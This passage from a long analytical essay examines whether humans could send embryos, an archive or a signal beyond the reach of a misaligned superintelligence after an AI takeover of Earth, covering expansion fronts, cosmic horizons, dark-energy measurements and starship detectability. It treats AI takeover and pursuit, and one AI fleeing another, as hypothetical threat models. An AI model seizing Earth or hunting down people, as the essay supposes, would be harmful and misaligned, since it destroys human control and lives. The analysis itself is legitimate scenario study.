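A slow seed would have a better chance against an AI whose probes settled one star and built up an industry there before moving on to the next. If the probes travel at speed v, each hop is s light years long, and building the next generation takes r years, the expansion front moves at s/(s/v + r), which can be much slower than the probes. For hops of five light years at 0.5c, if the probes need 500 years at each stop, like the design from 1980, the front moves at just under 0.01c, and a seed at 0.1c would travel about ten times as fast. If they need 40 years, which is Sandberg's estimate of how long it takes to put a new system to use, the front moves at 0.1c and the seed only keeps pace.

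Older estimates of how fast a civilisation would spread are slower still. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that slow starships would take 50 million to one billion years to settle the Galaxy's disc, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* puts the maximum at under a billion. The disc is about 100,000 light years across, so even settling it in 50 million years implies a front moving at about 0.002c. The 100,000-person ring ship, at 0.01c, could stay ahead of that front for as long as the ship kept working.

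This assumes that the AI never sends a probe past the nearest stars. Armstrong and Sandberg see no reason for it to limit itself that way. A probe coasting through space uses no more energy to go 1,000 light years than to go five, so the only drawbacks of a more distant star are a longer wait and a greater risk from dust. The probes they describe would reach nearly every star within two or three generations, and the edge of the expansion would move almost as fast as the probes themselves.

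A mixture of hops and long flights can be faster than either alone. Sandberg gives the example of two groups racing to a star 200 light years away. One has 80% of a solar system's resources, spends them all at once and arrives after 240 years at 0.83c. The other can only reach 0.55c, so a direct flight would take more than 360 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather resources for at least seven years but no more than 40. Sandberg calls the first group's choice a major strategic mistake, because it could have used the nearby stars too. A seed that heads straight for a distant refuge makes the same mistake, although a crew fleeing an AI has little time to stop and build.

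### Whether anyone could catch the leader

In these races, people might be able to protect themselves by starting to spread first. The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He suggested that an AI with good goals could defend people against a later, hostile AI by using its lead to begin "superexponential replication in space", so that no later AI could ever catch up. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter, as it would if robot factories kept designing faster factories. Shulman expected the friendly AI to build weapons as well.

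Another commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that nothing can grow like that for long in space. Once the leader has filled the space near home, it can only expand outwards at the speed of its probes, so the volume it holds grows with the cube of time. Shulman agreed, but answered that by then the followers have missed their chance. If both sides end up expanding at the same speed, the distance between them stays constant. For example, a 20-year lead at 0.5c is a gap of ten light years.

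MichaelStJules accepted this for the frontier but asked what would happen to the space behind it. A follower 20 years behind would have covered 51% of the leader's volume after the leader had expanded for 100 years, and 94% after 1,000 years. Most of what the leader owned would therefore be within the follower's reach, and the leader would have to defend it or use it up first. MichaelStJules doubted that the leader could use everything up quickly enough if the follower were only months behind. Sandberg avoids this problem by assuming that nobody can profitably seize what someone else has claimed, since the owner could destroy it first. In the MIRI interview, he had listed whether invaders or defenders have the advantage as a question that still needed research.

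Shulman's argument is convincing about the frontier, but it depends on the leader growing at least as fast as its followers. The comments under *3 stages of competition for the long term future* include a similar claim that whoever first starts to surround the Sun with solar collectors will probably dominate everyone else. One commenter refers to an economic argument that an actor with more than half of all resources would gain an ever larger share if it refused to trade, but could not tell whether anything about settling the solar system would add to this advantage. Under either argument, a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would have the advantage, and a seed with a few hundred tonnes of equipment would be very far behind.

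A head start would not help the seed much in a race to replicate. Suppose the seed's factories double every ten years, the AI's double every year, and both sides start with the same amount of machinery. With a 20-year lead, the seed doubles twice, so it has four times as much machinery as the AI when the AI starts. The AI catches up just over two years later. The calculation is the same as for the chase, with doublings per year in place of speeds. In practice, the AI would start with a whole planet's industry, and a seed travelling to Proxima at 0.1c could not start building until it arrived, more than 42 years after launch.

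A seed could keep up only if it replicated as fast as the AI, which rules out living crews and embryos. It might resemble Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. They calculate that one gram of diamond, storing data in two kinds of carbon atom, could hold roughly all the information in the world plus the brain connections of everybody in Britain. A replicator carrying such a record could travel fast and spread widely, and might one day rebuild people from it. But only a very capable AI could design the replicator, and another would have to run it after launch. If people had an AI they could trust with these tasks, they could ask it to defend the Earth, as Shulman proposed, and would have much less reason to leave.

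## Whether a seed could pass beyond the AI's reach for good

A faster pursuer will eventually catch a seed unless something stops the pursuit. The expansion of space might, and the "Escape" plan in *AI Safety without Alignment* depends on this. The plan is to send out human biological information at or near the speed of light, and its only assumption about the AI is that it cannot break the laws of physics. The post acknowledges that the plan would be very hard to carry out and might take longer than building the superintelligence.

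### How expansion limits travel

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) explains the limit using the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy makes space expand ever faster. In the long run, the distances between groups of galaxies double every 12 billion years. Light still covers one light year each year, but as the gaps grow, each light year is a smaller part of the journey.

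The effect is easiest to see if we measure all distances on a map of the universe as it is today. If distances doubled every 12 billion years, light leaving today would cross about 8.7 billion light years of that map in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, and a quarter as much in the 12 billion after that. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years, however long the light travelled. Space is currently expanding a little faster than this simple model assumes, and Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light years.

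A sphere of that radius is the reachable region, the part of the universe that something leaving now could ever reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe. Its edge is the event horizon. A signal that leaves today gets closer and closer to the horizon but never reaches it, although the post treats the horizon as somewhere to send things. A signal that leaves next year will fall about one light year short of where today's could get, so the region's radius shrinks by about that much each year. Ord calculates that about three galaxies a year drop out of reach.

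Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, and the expansion of the universe will never separate them. A seed that settles anywhere in the Local Group therefore stays within the AI's reach permanently. The neighbouring groups will remain reachable for about 150 billion years. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that an object has to leave at more than 0.01c to get past the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies. The 100,000-person ring ship would cruise at about that speed.

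### What a 20-year lead buys

Suppose people send a message by radio or laser, and the AI sends a signal 20 years later. The message can reach a shell of space 20 light years thick that the AI's signal never can. The shell's share of the reachable volume is about three times its thickness divided by the radius, or 3 × 20 / 16.5 billion, which is 3.6 billionths. That is about 70 of the 20 billion galaxies, or 60 at Ord's rounded rate of three a year.

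Sixty galaxies would be a large refuge, but the message could not reach them in a reasonable time. On today's map, the distance it has left to travel halves roughly every 12 billion years, and shrinking that distance from 16.5 billion light years to 20 light years takes about 30 halvings. The message would enter the shell about 355 billion years from now, when the universe will be 27 times its present age.

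Expansion would also have stretched the message by a factor of almost 900 million. A radio wave that began 3 cm long would be 26,000 km long, twice the width of the Earth. Ord notes that expansion slows a signal by the same factor that it stretches the wavelength, so a genome that took 27 days to transmit would take about 64 million years to receive.

The senders could not pick out the right galaxies either. They would need to know the distance to the horizon to within one part in 800 million, but Ord says cosmologists know the model's parameters only to about 1%. They could broadcast in every direction, but then the signal would be far weaker still.

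At closer galaxies, a message's lead over the AI's signal grows as the universe expands. If the message arrives after distances have increased tenfold, a 20-year lead becomes 200 years. That might give the recipients time to act on the message, but they would still be within the AI's reach.

The horizon matters only once someone receives the signal and turns its message into something that stays in one place, because nothing could overtake the signal before then anyway.

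### Why a slightly faster probe erases the lead

The post allows for sending the information "near" the speed of light, which would mean sending an archive or some other physical cargo. Traveling even slightly slower than light makes an enormous difference.

A coasting spacecraft slows down as space expands, because it keeps arriving among galaxies that are already moving away in the same direction. According to *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*, the craft's momentum relative to its surroundings halves when distances double. Momentum is γmv, where m is the craft's mass, v is its speed and γ is the factor used earlier to calculate launch energy. At first the speed barely changes, because a craft close to light speed can lose a lot of momentum without losing much speed. A seed launched at 0.99c would still be moving at 0.96c after 11 billion years, but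 would slow to 0.57c after 39 billion years and 0.07c after 79 billion years.

The table applies this rule with Ord's values for the expansion of the universe. Distances are scaled to the universe's present size, and the craft never fires an engine after launch.

| Launch speed | Farthest it can ever get, in light years | Share of light's distance | Share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|---|
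| 0.1c | 0.8 billion | 5% | 0.01% |
| 0.5c | 4.3 billion | 26% | 2% |
| 0.9c | 10.2 billion | 62% | 23% |
| 0.99c | 14.2 billion | 86% | 64% |
| 0.999c | 15.7 billion | 95% | 87% |
| Light | 16.5 billion | 100% | 100% |

These figures agree well with published ones. Sandberg reports a calculation by Stuart Armstrong in which a probe launched at 0.5c reaches about 4.0 billion light years and light reaches 15.4 billion, so the probe again gets 26% as far as light. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives more optimistic figures, with 72% of the volume at 0.9c and 97% at 0.99c. Those percentages are the speed cubed, so they apply only to a craft that keeps restoring its speed.

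At 0.99c, the seed falls 2.3 billion light years short of the farthest point light could reach. Its 20-year lead takes it only about 17 light years farther than a pursuer launched at the same speed. A pursuer launched about 5 cm per second faster, which would take roughly a hundred-millionth more energy, could eventually get just as far. Catching the seed sooner would take a larger but still tiny increase in speed. By Sandberg's rule of thumb, an extra billionth of light speed, or 30 cm per second, makes up for a year's delay over a billion light years.

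By the same calculation, a seed launched at 0.98c would need a head start of about a billion years to escape a pursuer launched at 0.99c for good. At 0.5c, it would need around 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. Sandberg is right that a slower group can permanently outrun a faster one if it starts early enough, but nobody will have that much warning of a takeover.

The AI could extend its reach even without a faster launch. Probes like those that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could stop in a galaxy, build new rockets and set off again at full speed. In Armstrong's calculation, stopping once every billion years extends the range of a 0.5c probe from 4.0 to 7.5 billion light years. A seed able to copy itself could do this too, but it would stop in galaxies that the AI can also reach.

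### Where only a signal could go

"Escape" looks better if the AI's probes are made of matter and the message is not. Even if the AI launches at 0.99c on the day the message leaves, probes that coast will never reach the outer 36% of the reachable volume, about seven billion galaxies. Probes that keep topping up their speed will still miss 3%, or about 600 million galaxies. The message's head start makes almost no difference to these figures. The message would pass the coasting probes' limit after 34 billion years and the limit for probes that top up after 79 billion, both much shorter waits than 355 billion years.

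The AI could still send its own signal, but if it only wants raw material, it would gain little from signaling galaxies it can never visit. This is the strongest argument for "Escape", but it supports only the version that travels at exactly the speed of light.

The 100-metre dishes could send one bit 10 light years with about 360 joules, but sending one bit to the edge of the coasting probes' range would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 500 years. Dishes 1,000 km across at both ends would reduce that to about the energy in a litre of petrol. But people would have to build their dish before the takeover, and the recipients would need one as large.

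### Surviving the trip

A physical seed would have to keep working for longer than the Earth has existed. At 0.99c it would cover nearly 12 billion light years in the first 23 billion years, while about 6.6 billion years would pass on board. The record for a stored human embryo is 30 years. Ord suggests using damage-resistant materials, self-repair and several craft, and thinks the journey would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. A machine that carries a digital record and repairs its own memory is about the only cargo that might survive the trip, but nobody knows how to build one that lasts even a million years.

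A living crew could in principle make the trip within a lifetime. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that a rocket that kept accelerating could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of ship time. More than ten billion years would pass outside, so the ship's clocks would have to run over 100 million times slower on average. Bringing one kilogram to the necessary speed would take as much energy as the world uses in about 14,000 years. Sandberg notes that at such speeds even the afterglow of the Big Bang becomes dangerous, because its photons hit the ship hard enough to create new particles and exert a noticeable drag.

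At 0.99c the danger is ordinary gas and dust. If interstellar gas is as dense as Sandberg assumes, each square metre of the seed's front would absorb about 1.1 million watts until the seed left the Galaxy, some 800 times the strength of sunlight at the Earth. The gas between galaxies is far thinner. Dust is harder to plan for, because the seed is likely to hit a larger grain on a longer trip. On Sandberg's estimates, if a craft passes through a thousand times as much dust, the largest grain it should expect to hit is 16 to 190 times as wide.

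To brake from 0.99c and stop at its destination, a fusion rocket with the exhaust speed that Sandberg assumes would need a mass of about 4.6 billion tonnes for every tonne it delivers. Ord points out that the expansion of the universe could do part of the braking without fuel. If the seed coasted for 39 billion years, expansion would slow it to 0.57c, and the rocket would then need a mass of about 240 tonnes for every tonne delivered. But any pursuer with a better engine could stop earlier and be waiting.

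### If dark energy is weakening

All these distances assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent measurements cast doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that its first three years of data suggest the expansion of the universe is still speeding up, but less and less strongly. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling she was very convinced by the result. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou said that although the DESI team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong.

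The signal of changing dark energy appears only when researchers combine DESI's map with other data. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds no significant preference for it in the DESI data alone. Adding measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow raises the preference to about 3σ, which chance would produce about once in 370 tries. When supernovae are also included, the preference in the second DESI data release is as much as 4.2σ, according to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026).

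The evidence for changing dark energy has since weakened. *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that one supernova team now gets 3.2σ after recalibrating its data. The paper also tests five models of changing dark energy on three sets of supernovae, with results from 2.1σ to 3.7σ. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) combines two of the main samples, for a total of 2,884 supernovae, and reports 2.5σ or 3.1σ depending on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable parameters, gave only a weak preference for changing dark energy. The evidence deserves planners' attention but is too weak to treat as a discovery.

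The important quantity for a seed is w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, a horizon still exists but may be in a different place. Tucker's best fit for w today is −0.86. If w stayed at that value permanently, light could reach about 21 billion light years instead of 16.5 billion, and the reachable region would have twice the volume. That shift in the horizon is more than 200 million times the thickness of the 20-light-year shell.

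If w rises above −1/3 and stays there, the horizon disappears. In a universe that behaved as if it contained only ordinary matter (w = 0), distances would grow as time to the power 2/3. The distance light covers on today's map would grow as the cube root of time, slowly but without limit. The AI could eventually reach any galaxy, so no head start would keep a seed out of its reach for good.

Tucker's fit also includes a rate of change in w. At that rate, w would pass −1/3 in roughly ten billion years, but the formula describes the past, and there is no physical reason to expect it to hold that far ahead. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) fits a specific physical model and finds that acceleration ends 27 to 92 billion years from now. In that model, the universe then keeps expanding at a slowing rate, with no event horizon. The 20-light-year shell would stop being a refuge while a message sent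 toward it still had most of its journey ahead.

In other models, the universe collapses. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) gives a best-fit total lifespan of 33 billion years, of which about 19 billion remain. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines a different model and, assuming that model is right, finds a 93.8% preference for a future change that may lead to collapse. A collapsing universe would still have places the AI could not reach in time, but the collapse would destroy the seed along with everything else. As space contracted, coasting probes would also regain the momentum they had lost.

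Better maps may not settle the matter. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, argues that the DESI results count against the standard history of expansion but do not establish that dark energy itself is changing, because a different law of gravity could produce exactly the same history. Two theories that give the same past expansion can still predict different expansion over the next hundred billion years, and the horizon depends on the whole future of the expansion. Anyone sending a message today would not know whether there is a horizon.

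## Whether a seed could stay hidden

A seed that cannot outrun the AI's probes might still survive if the AI never learns where it is. Although space is dark and mostly empty, a ship leaves traces at every stage from its design to the first lights at its destination. One good sighting may be enough to reveal its course, because a ship with its engine off coasts in a nearly straight line. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, suggest looking for alien ships by tracing their paths, since a fast object whose path begins at one star and ends at another is very unlikely to be natural.

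### Records on Earth

An AI in control of the Earth could probably learn most of what it needed to find a seed without using a telescope. It could read the design files, orders for parts, launch permits and tracking data. Building a ship weighing hundreds of tonnes would involve thousands of people, and the AI could question them. If the builders had used AI to design the ship, the misaligned AI might have the files even before the takeover.

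The builders could delete their own files, but suppliers, insurers and radar stations would have records too. A better precaution is to keep the destination out of the records, for instance by selecting it at random on board after launch. The AI could still use the recorded mass, engine and launch date to work out how far away the ship was and roughly how much heat it gave off.

### Light from the engine

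Accelerating one tonne to 0.1c over a year takes at least 14 billion watts on average, about the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. A fusion rocket needs far more if it must also carry propellant for braking. With an exhaust speed of 0.03c, the exhaust would carry about a trillion watts for each tonne delivered. The exhaust of the 330-tonne embryo ship would carry about 320 trillion watts, or 16 times the rate at which the world uses energy.

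The radiation a ship gives off depends on its engine. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), a ship driven by fusion explosions might give off flashes of X-rays, while a fusion-powered ion engine would glow mainly in ultraviolet or visible light. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) reports that the engineer Robert Zubrin calculated in 1995 that such ships could be detected from up to hundreds of light years away in visible light and thousands in low-frequency radio waves.

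*Novel Technosignatures* (2020) lists one of Zubrin's enormous nuclear ships, which would radiate 120,000 trillion watts and be visible to a telescope 300 light years away. If 1% of the embryo ship's exhaust power came out as light, the same telescope could see it from about 1.5 light years. After a year of steady acceleration to 0.1c, the ship would be 0.05 light years away, so the telescope could follow the whole burn. Spreading the burn over ten years would make the engine a tenth as bright but shorten the ship's head start by about four and a half years.

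The light from the burn passes the Earth only once, so an AI that took over ten years later could not observe it directly, but it could search the pictures that astronomers had already taken. Vidal and colleagues describe a modern search of sky photographs from 1950, which found nine points of light that were missing from an image taken half an hour earlier. Other researchers argue that these points are flaws in the photographic plates. A starship's engine would be easier to confirm, because it would appear in image after image for a year.

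A laser launch would produce no exhaust, but its light could still be detected. *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2015) models a microwave beam pushing a one-tonne craft from Earth to Mars. Accelerating the craft at 1 g takes 1.5 trillion watts, and about 10% of the beam leaks past the edges of the sail. A radio telescope 330 light years away could pick up the leak if the beam swept across it. The Mars craft needs the beam for three hours, whereas a seed accelerating at the same rate to 0.1c would need it pointed in almost the same direction for 35 days.

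A gentler push lasting a year would take about 140 billion watts per tonne. Lubin (2016) calculates in *The Search for Directed Intelligence* that a 100-billion-watt laser array 10 km across would look as bright as the brightest stars to an observer in the beam 1,000 light years away. By the end of the year, the beam from such an array would be about 100 km wide at the seed, so most of the light would miss any sail a one-tonne craft could carry.

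The leaked light travels ahead of the seed, away from the Earth, so it would alert the AI only if the AI already had telescopes farther out. The array is the greater danger, because nobody could hide a machine that size and its pointing records would reveal the seed's direction. The sail would also reflect much of the beam back towards the array, where ordinary telescopes could see it.

### Heat in flight

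Once a ship's engine stops, its main detectable trace is heat. All the power it uses for lighting, pumps and computers eventually leaves as infrared radiation. A ship carrying 1,000 people and using one kilowatt per person would give off a million watts.

Suppose this ship is 1,000 astronomical units (au) away, where one au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A ship at 0.1c gets that far in about two months. By the time its heat reaches the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 2.8 × 10^29 square metres, so each square metre receives about 3.5 × 10^-24 watts. A mirror of 10 square kilometres would collect about 1,800 infrared photons a second.

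The AI would have to pick these out from the glow of warm dust in the inner solar system, which Lubin shows is brightest at around the same wavelength. At a typical brightness, the dust would add roughly 10,000 photons a second to the same spot in the image. A ten-second exposure would still reveal the ship if the mirror were cold enough that its own heat didn't hide the ship's signal.

Finding the right spot takes longer. Such a mirror can distinguish about 10^18 spots across the sky. With a billion-pixel camera and ten-second exposures, one telescope would take 400 years to cover them all, and a thousand telescopes would take five months. If launch records narrowed the search to within one degree of the right direction, a single telescope could cover that area in 11 days.

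Distance makes the seed much harder to detect. After 20 years at 0.1c it would be two light years away, and the same mirror would collect only one photon every nine seconds. To get back to 1,800 a second, the AI would need 160,000 square kilometres of mirror. That is about 0.2% of Mercury's surface area, and Armstrong and Sandberg's expansion plan involves dismantling the whole planet.

The crew could also put a cold screen between the ship and the Sun and radiate the ship's heat forwards. If the screen hid the ship from everything within 10 degrees of the line back to the Sun, a telescope would have to move about 0.35 light years to one side to see past it when the ship was two light years from the Sun. A probe travelling at 0.5c could cover that distance in eight or nine months. The crew would also have to keep radio silence for the whole voyage.

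The thin gas between the stars would heat a ship even if everything on board was switched off. Hoang and Loeb (2020) calculate this heating in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*. With one hydrogen atom in every cubic centimetre, each square metre of the ship's front absorbs about 31 watts at 0.1c, so a front of 100 square metres would absorb about 3,000 watts. The heating rises with the cube of the speed, so it is about 125 times as strong at 0.5c and a thousandth as strong at 0.01c.

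Present telescopes would rarely notice the seed. Hoang and Loeb state in their abstract that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect a craft moving at 0.1c at a distance of 100 au if it was at least 100 metres across, though their detailed results put the minimum at about 400 metres. The seed would pass that distance in six days.

A ship travelling close to the speed of light could also reveal itself by scattering the faint microwaves left over from the Big Bang, as Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) point out in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*. For an observer near the ship's path, the scattered radiation would quickly brighten while its apparent temperature fell, a pattern they think no natural object produces. The pattern is clear in their results at 0.95c and 0.99c but much weaker at 0.64c, and they had not yet worked out how far away anyone could detect it. Ordinary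 waste heat is a far more serious problem for the seeds that people have some hope of building.

Reflected sunlight is faint by comparison. At 1,000 au, the sunlight falling on 100 square metres of hull is about 0.14 watts. But if the AI did see the seed, its colour would show at once that it was artificial. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada, 2012) notes that light reflected from a moving ship shifts in wavelength twice, once when it reaches the ship and again when it leaves. A seed receding at 0.1c would stretch the wavelength by 22%. The fastest large natural object the paper lists is a neutron star moving at no more than 0.5% of the speed of light. A black hole might in rare cases fling out a planet at 0.1c, but the AI would not mistake a seed moving that fast for an ordinary rock.

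### Braking and settling in

To stop, a ship has to lose all the energy it gained at launch. A fusion rocket brakes by firing its exhaust at the destination, towards any probe already there. A magnetic sail, a large loop of wire whose magnetic field drags on the surrounding gas, needs no propellant but gives off low-frequency radio waves. Vidal and colleagues report Zubrin's conclusion that these waves are the most detectable radiation a starship produces. *Novel Technosignatures* lists 80 to 2,000 trillion watts for Zubrin's magnetic sails.

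The embryo ship would shed about 470 billion watts if it braked over ten years. If only 1% of this became radio waves, the detection range would be about 130 times shorter than for the weakest of Zubrin's sails but would probably still cover the nearest stars. A signal from Proxima Centauri would take just over four years to reach the Sun, and a pursuer travelling at 0.5c would take another eight and a half years to arrive, so the settlers would have less than 13 years to prepare.

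After that, the settlers would have to hide a working colony. Loeb and Turner (2011), in *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, calculate that an eight-metre telescope could detect the lights of a city like Tokyo from 100 au in half an hour. At Proxima, the same city would be about 100,000 times too faint for the deepest Hubble images, even without the star's glare. So a small colony might be safe from telescopes in our solar system but not from one in its own. Loeb and Turner mention that a civilisation could hide underground. That would block its light, but its heat would still escape at the surface.

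### The quietest options

A seed with living people on board can't be cold, so the quietest options carry no awake crew or try to confuse the search.

| Option | How it avoids notice | What could give it away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold archive among natural objects | Small, dull and without power | Its speed, or a glint of sunlight | Friendly finders may miss it too |
| Dormant capsule in the outer solar system | Buried in ice, at the same temperature | Launch records | The AI may mine its hiding place |
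| Many decoys | The AI can't tell which ship is real | Engine light, which reveals each ship's mass | The AI may be able to chase them all |
| Destination picked in flight | Nobody on Earth knows it | The burn that changes course | Few stars are within reach of a turn |

A needle-shaped archive with a front of one square centimetre, travelling at 0.1c, would absorb only about 0.003 watts from the gas it hits. At 1,000 au, the 10-square-kilometre mirror would catch a few of its photons a day. Close to a star, the archive would also have to avoid glinting. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes finding alien probes by looking for sunlight flashing off their surfaces, and *A glint in the eye* (2021) notes that even a small piece of metal broken off a probe will glint. A rough, dark coating would reduce glinting, and a slow archive with such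 a coating might pass for a natural object. Vidal and colleagues cite a claim that one "dark comet", a small body whose path gravity alone does not explain, is really the Soviet Venera 2 spacecraft.

Camouflage works best when the archive is moving slowly enough that a pursuer could easily catch it if the pursuer knew where to go. Camouflage also defeats the archive's purpose, because any marking that helped a future civilisation find the archive, like the pattern proposed for the lunar archive, would help the AI find it too.

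Present rockets could deliver a living cargo for only one of these options, a capsule of frozen embryos in the outer solar system. At Voyager 1's speed, the capsule would take about 14 years to reach 50 au, in the Kuiper belt of icy bodies beyond Neptune, though it would need some way to stop there. Beyond about 25 au, by Hoang and Loeb's formula, sunlight cannot warm a dark object above the temperature of liquid nitrogen, so the freezer would need no power. If a machine buried the capsule 10 to 20 metres deep in a comet, the ice would shield the embryos from radiation roughly as well as the Earth's atmosphere does.

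People know very little about objects this small at such distances. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2011) estimates that searches have covered at most a thousandth of the asteroid and Kuiper belts finely enough to find a probe 1 to 10 metres across. It also shows that searching rules out a probe slowly. If a searcher starts with even odds that a probe is there and finds nothing after searching a fraction f of the region, the chance that there is no probe is 1/(2 − f). Searching half the region raises that chance only from 50% to 67%. To be 99% sure that there is no probe, the AI would have to search 99% of the region.

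A capsule would be easier to find if it became active and gave off its own light. Loeb and Turner note that reflected sunlight fades with the fourth power of an object's distance, because it spreads out on the way there and back, while an object's own light fades only with the square. Comparing an object's brightness at different distances therefore shows whether it produces its own light. Eldadi and Loeb (2026) tried this on existing records in *A Framework for Applying the Loeb–Turner α-Slope Test to Archival Photometry*, but could not get a clear result even for Pluto. Their analysis labelled 24 objects as self-lit, but all the data for these came from the two Pan-STARRS telescopes, which suggests a calibration error. They expect the Vera Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey to provide good enough data for hundreds of objects.

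Even a capsule perfectly hidden in a comet would remain in the solar system with the AI, so it would be safe only if the AI broke down before mining the comet for water and carbon.

Decoys need to look like the real ship, which takes a lot of mass or energy during launch. An observer who measures a ship's acceleration and the power and speed of its exhaust can work out its mass, so a decoy for a 330-tonne ship has to weigh about 330 tonnes or waste as much energy as if it did. Once the engines are off, a decoy can be lighter, because a light craft with a heater can give off as much heat as a heavy one. If 100 ships looked identical and the AI had ten pursuers, the real one would have a 90% chance of escaping the first attack, but an AI that could build 100 pursuers could send one after every ship.

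Choosing a destination in flight keeps it out of the records, but a fast ship is hard to turn. The sideways nudge of one metre per second that helps a seed avoid dust is far too small to redirect it to another star. At 0.1c, turning by 10 degrees requires a velocity change of about 5,200 km per second. With the fusion engine described earlier, this takes 0.8 tonnes of propellant for each tonne of ship, counting the propellant saved for braking as part of the ship. A ship able to turn by up to 10 degrees would have only about ten star systems to choose from within 50 light years, and the AI could send a probe to each.

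Choosing the ship's direction at random just before the main burn would let it head anywhere in the sky without using extra propellant. The exhaust would reveal that direction, so this would work only if no telescope recorded the burn or the AI never found the recording.

### When one AI flees another

Writers on AI races have imagined a similar escape, in which one superintelligence flees from a stronger rival. The rival tries to spot the fugitive's fleet and learn its destination. If it succeeds, it sends a faster fleet and gets there first. Otherwise, the fugitive may reach a star system, use its resources to build more ships, and end up with part of the galaxy.

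In one version, the fugitive settles Wolf 359, about eight light years from the Sun, while the leader takes Lalande 21185 and other stars at similar distances. This doesn't give the fugitive an advantage even at stars closer to Wolf 359 than to the leader's new colonies, such as Ross 154, because the leader can also send ships from its existing industrial base at the Sun. Ross 154 is less than 10 light years from the Sun and about 15 from Wolf 359. If both sides' ships fly at the same speed, one sent directly from the Sun will always arrive before one that left at the same time and stopped at Wolf 359. The fugitive can reach these stars first only if the leader is slow to send ships there.

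A human seed would also benefit from secrecy, but it could make much less use of the head start than a fugitive AI could, because it would grow far more slowly. In this scenario, a fugitive AI needs at most 3,000 hours, or about four months, to find its first usable ores, and its factories then multiply quickly. An embryo ship would need about 20 years just to raise its first adults, so it could not hold a star system against a rival that arrived ten years later with self-replicating machines. Unlike a fugitive AI that wants to grow, though, people could survive without competing for territory. A few thousand people could keep their settlement small and hard to detect, if they were willing to live that way permanently.

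The same source estimates that guarding a star system against intruders would take about 100 telescopes for the asteroid belt, one for each planet and its moons, and more for the outer belt of icy bodies. A single nuclear explosion would probably destroy each intruder. These are rough guesses and assume ships as conspicuous as Daedalus. A cold, needle-shaped probe might go undetected, but a ship carrying embryos would have to brake, which would make it visible. Guarding a system would take an AI a tiny fraction of the resources needed to settle it.

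### An AI that has no need to search

Hiding a seed's destination would not protect the seed from an AI that sends probes to every star, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's expansion plan. One of the probes would reach the destination anyway, so the seed would have to get there first and be able to defend itself.

A seed would be safer in the space between the stars. If the AI sent one probe directly to each of the 10,000 systems within 100 light years, and each probe detected anything within 100 au of its path, together they would scan only about one part in 700,000 of the volume within that distance. A seed drifting at a random point would almost certainly escape accidental discovery.

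It would also have no sunlight and no raw material except what it carried or found on a stray comet. Energy might be less of a problem than spare parts. A fusion reactor that wasted nothing could supply a million watts for 1,000 years from about 90 kg of fuel, but a ship that size would need constant repairs. An archive could drift for far longer, but it would be even less likely to be found than one near a star.

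According to one published argument, machine civilisations might leave more room than this. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) argues that they would spread quietly, with small probes, long hibernation and little use of local resources. They would aim to back up knowledge and life, and a rational AI would see huge engineering projects and uncontrolled copying as needless risks. In Ivliev's example, a civilisation launches one 10-kg probe a year at about 0.01c for 10,000 years, and each successful probe builds only two or three more.

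This would leave most of the resources in each system untouched, so a colony might live near a dormant probe for a long time. But Ivliev's programme is sparse only in that it puts few probes in each system. It still sends a probe to every accessible system within 100 light years. He lists scientific observation among the reasons for going, and a colony would be one of the most interesting things for a probe to observe.

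The hypothesis also assumes a cautious civilisation that values life and knowledge, whereas the AI people would most want to escape would try to get as much matter and energy as it could. Ivliev cites infrared searches that found no galaxies dominated by the waste heat of huge industries. That result is equally consistent with quiet expansion and with no expansion at all, and Ivliev thinks that probably no civilisation capable of reaching us has expanded.

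If an AI did spread this way, its probes would be slow enough to give a seed a long head start. A seed travelling at 0.1c would reach a star 50 light years away in 500 years, while one of Ivliev's probes would take 5,000. The colony would have at least 4,500 years before the first probe arrived. A 10-kg probe would not carry an eight-metre telescope, but it might be able to build one from local materials.

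## What must happen after arrival

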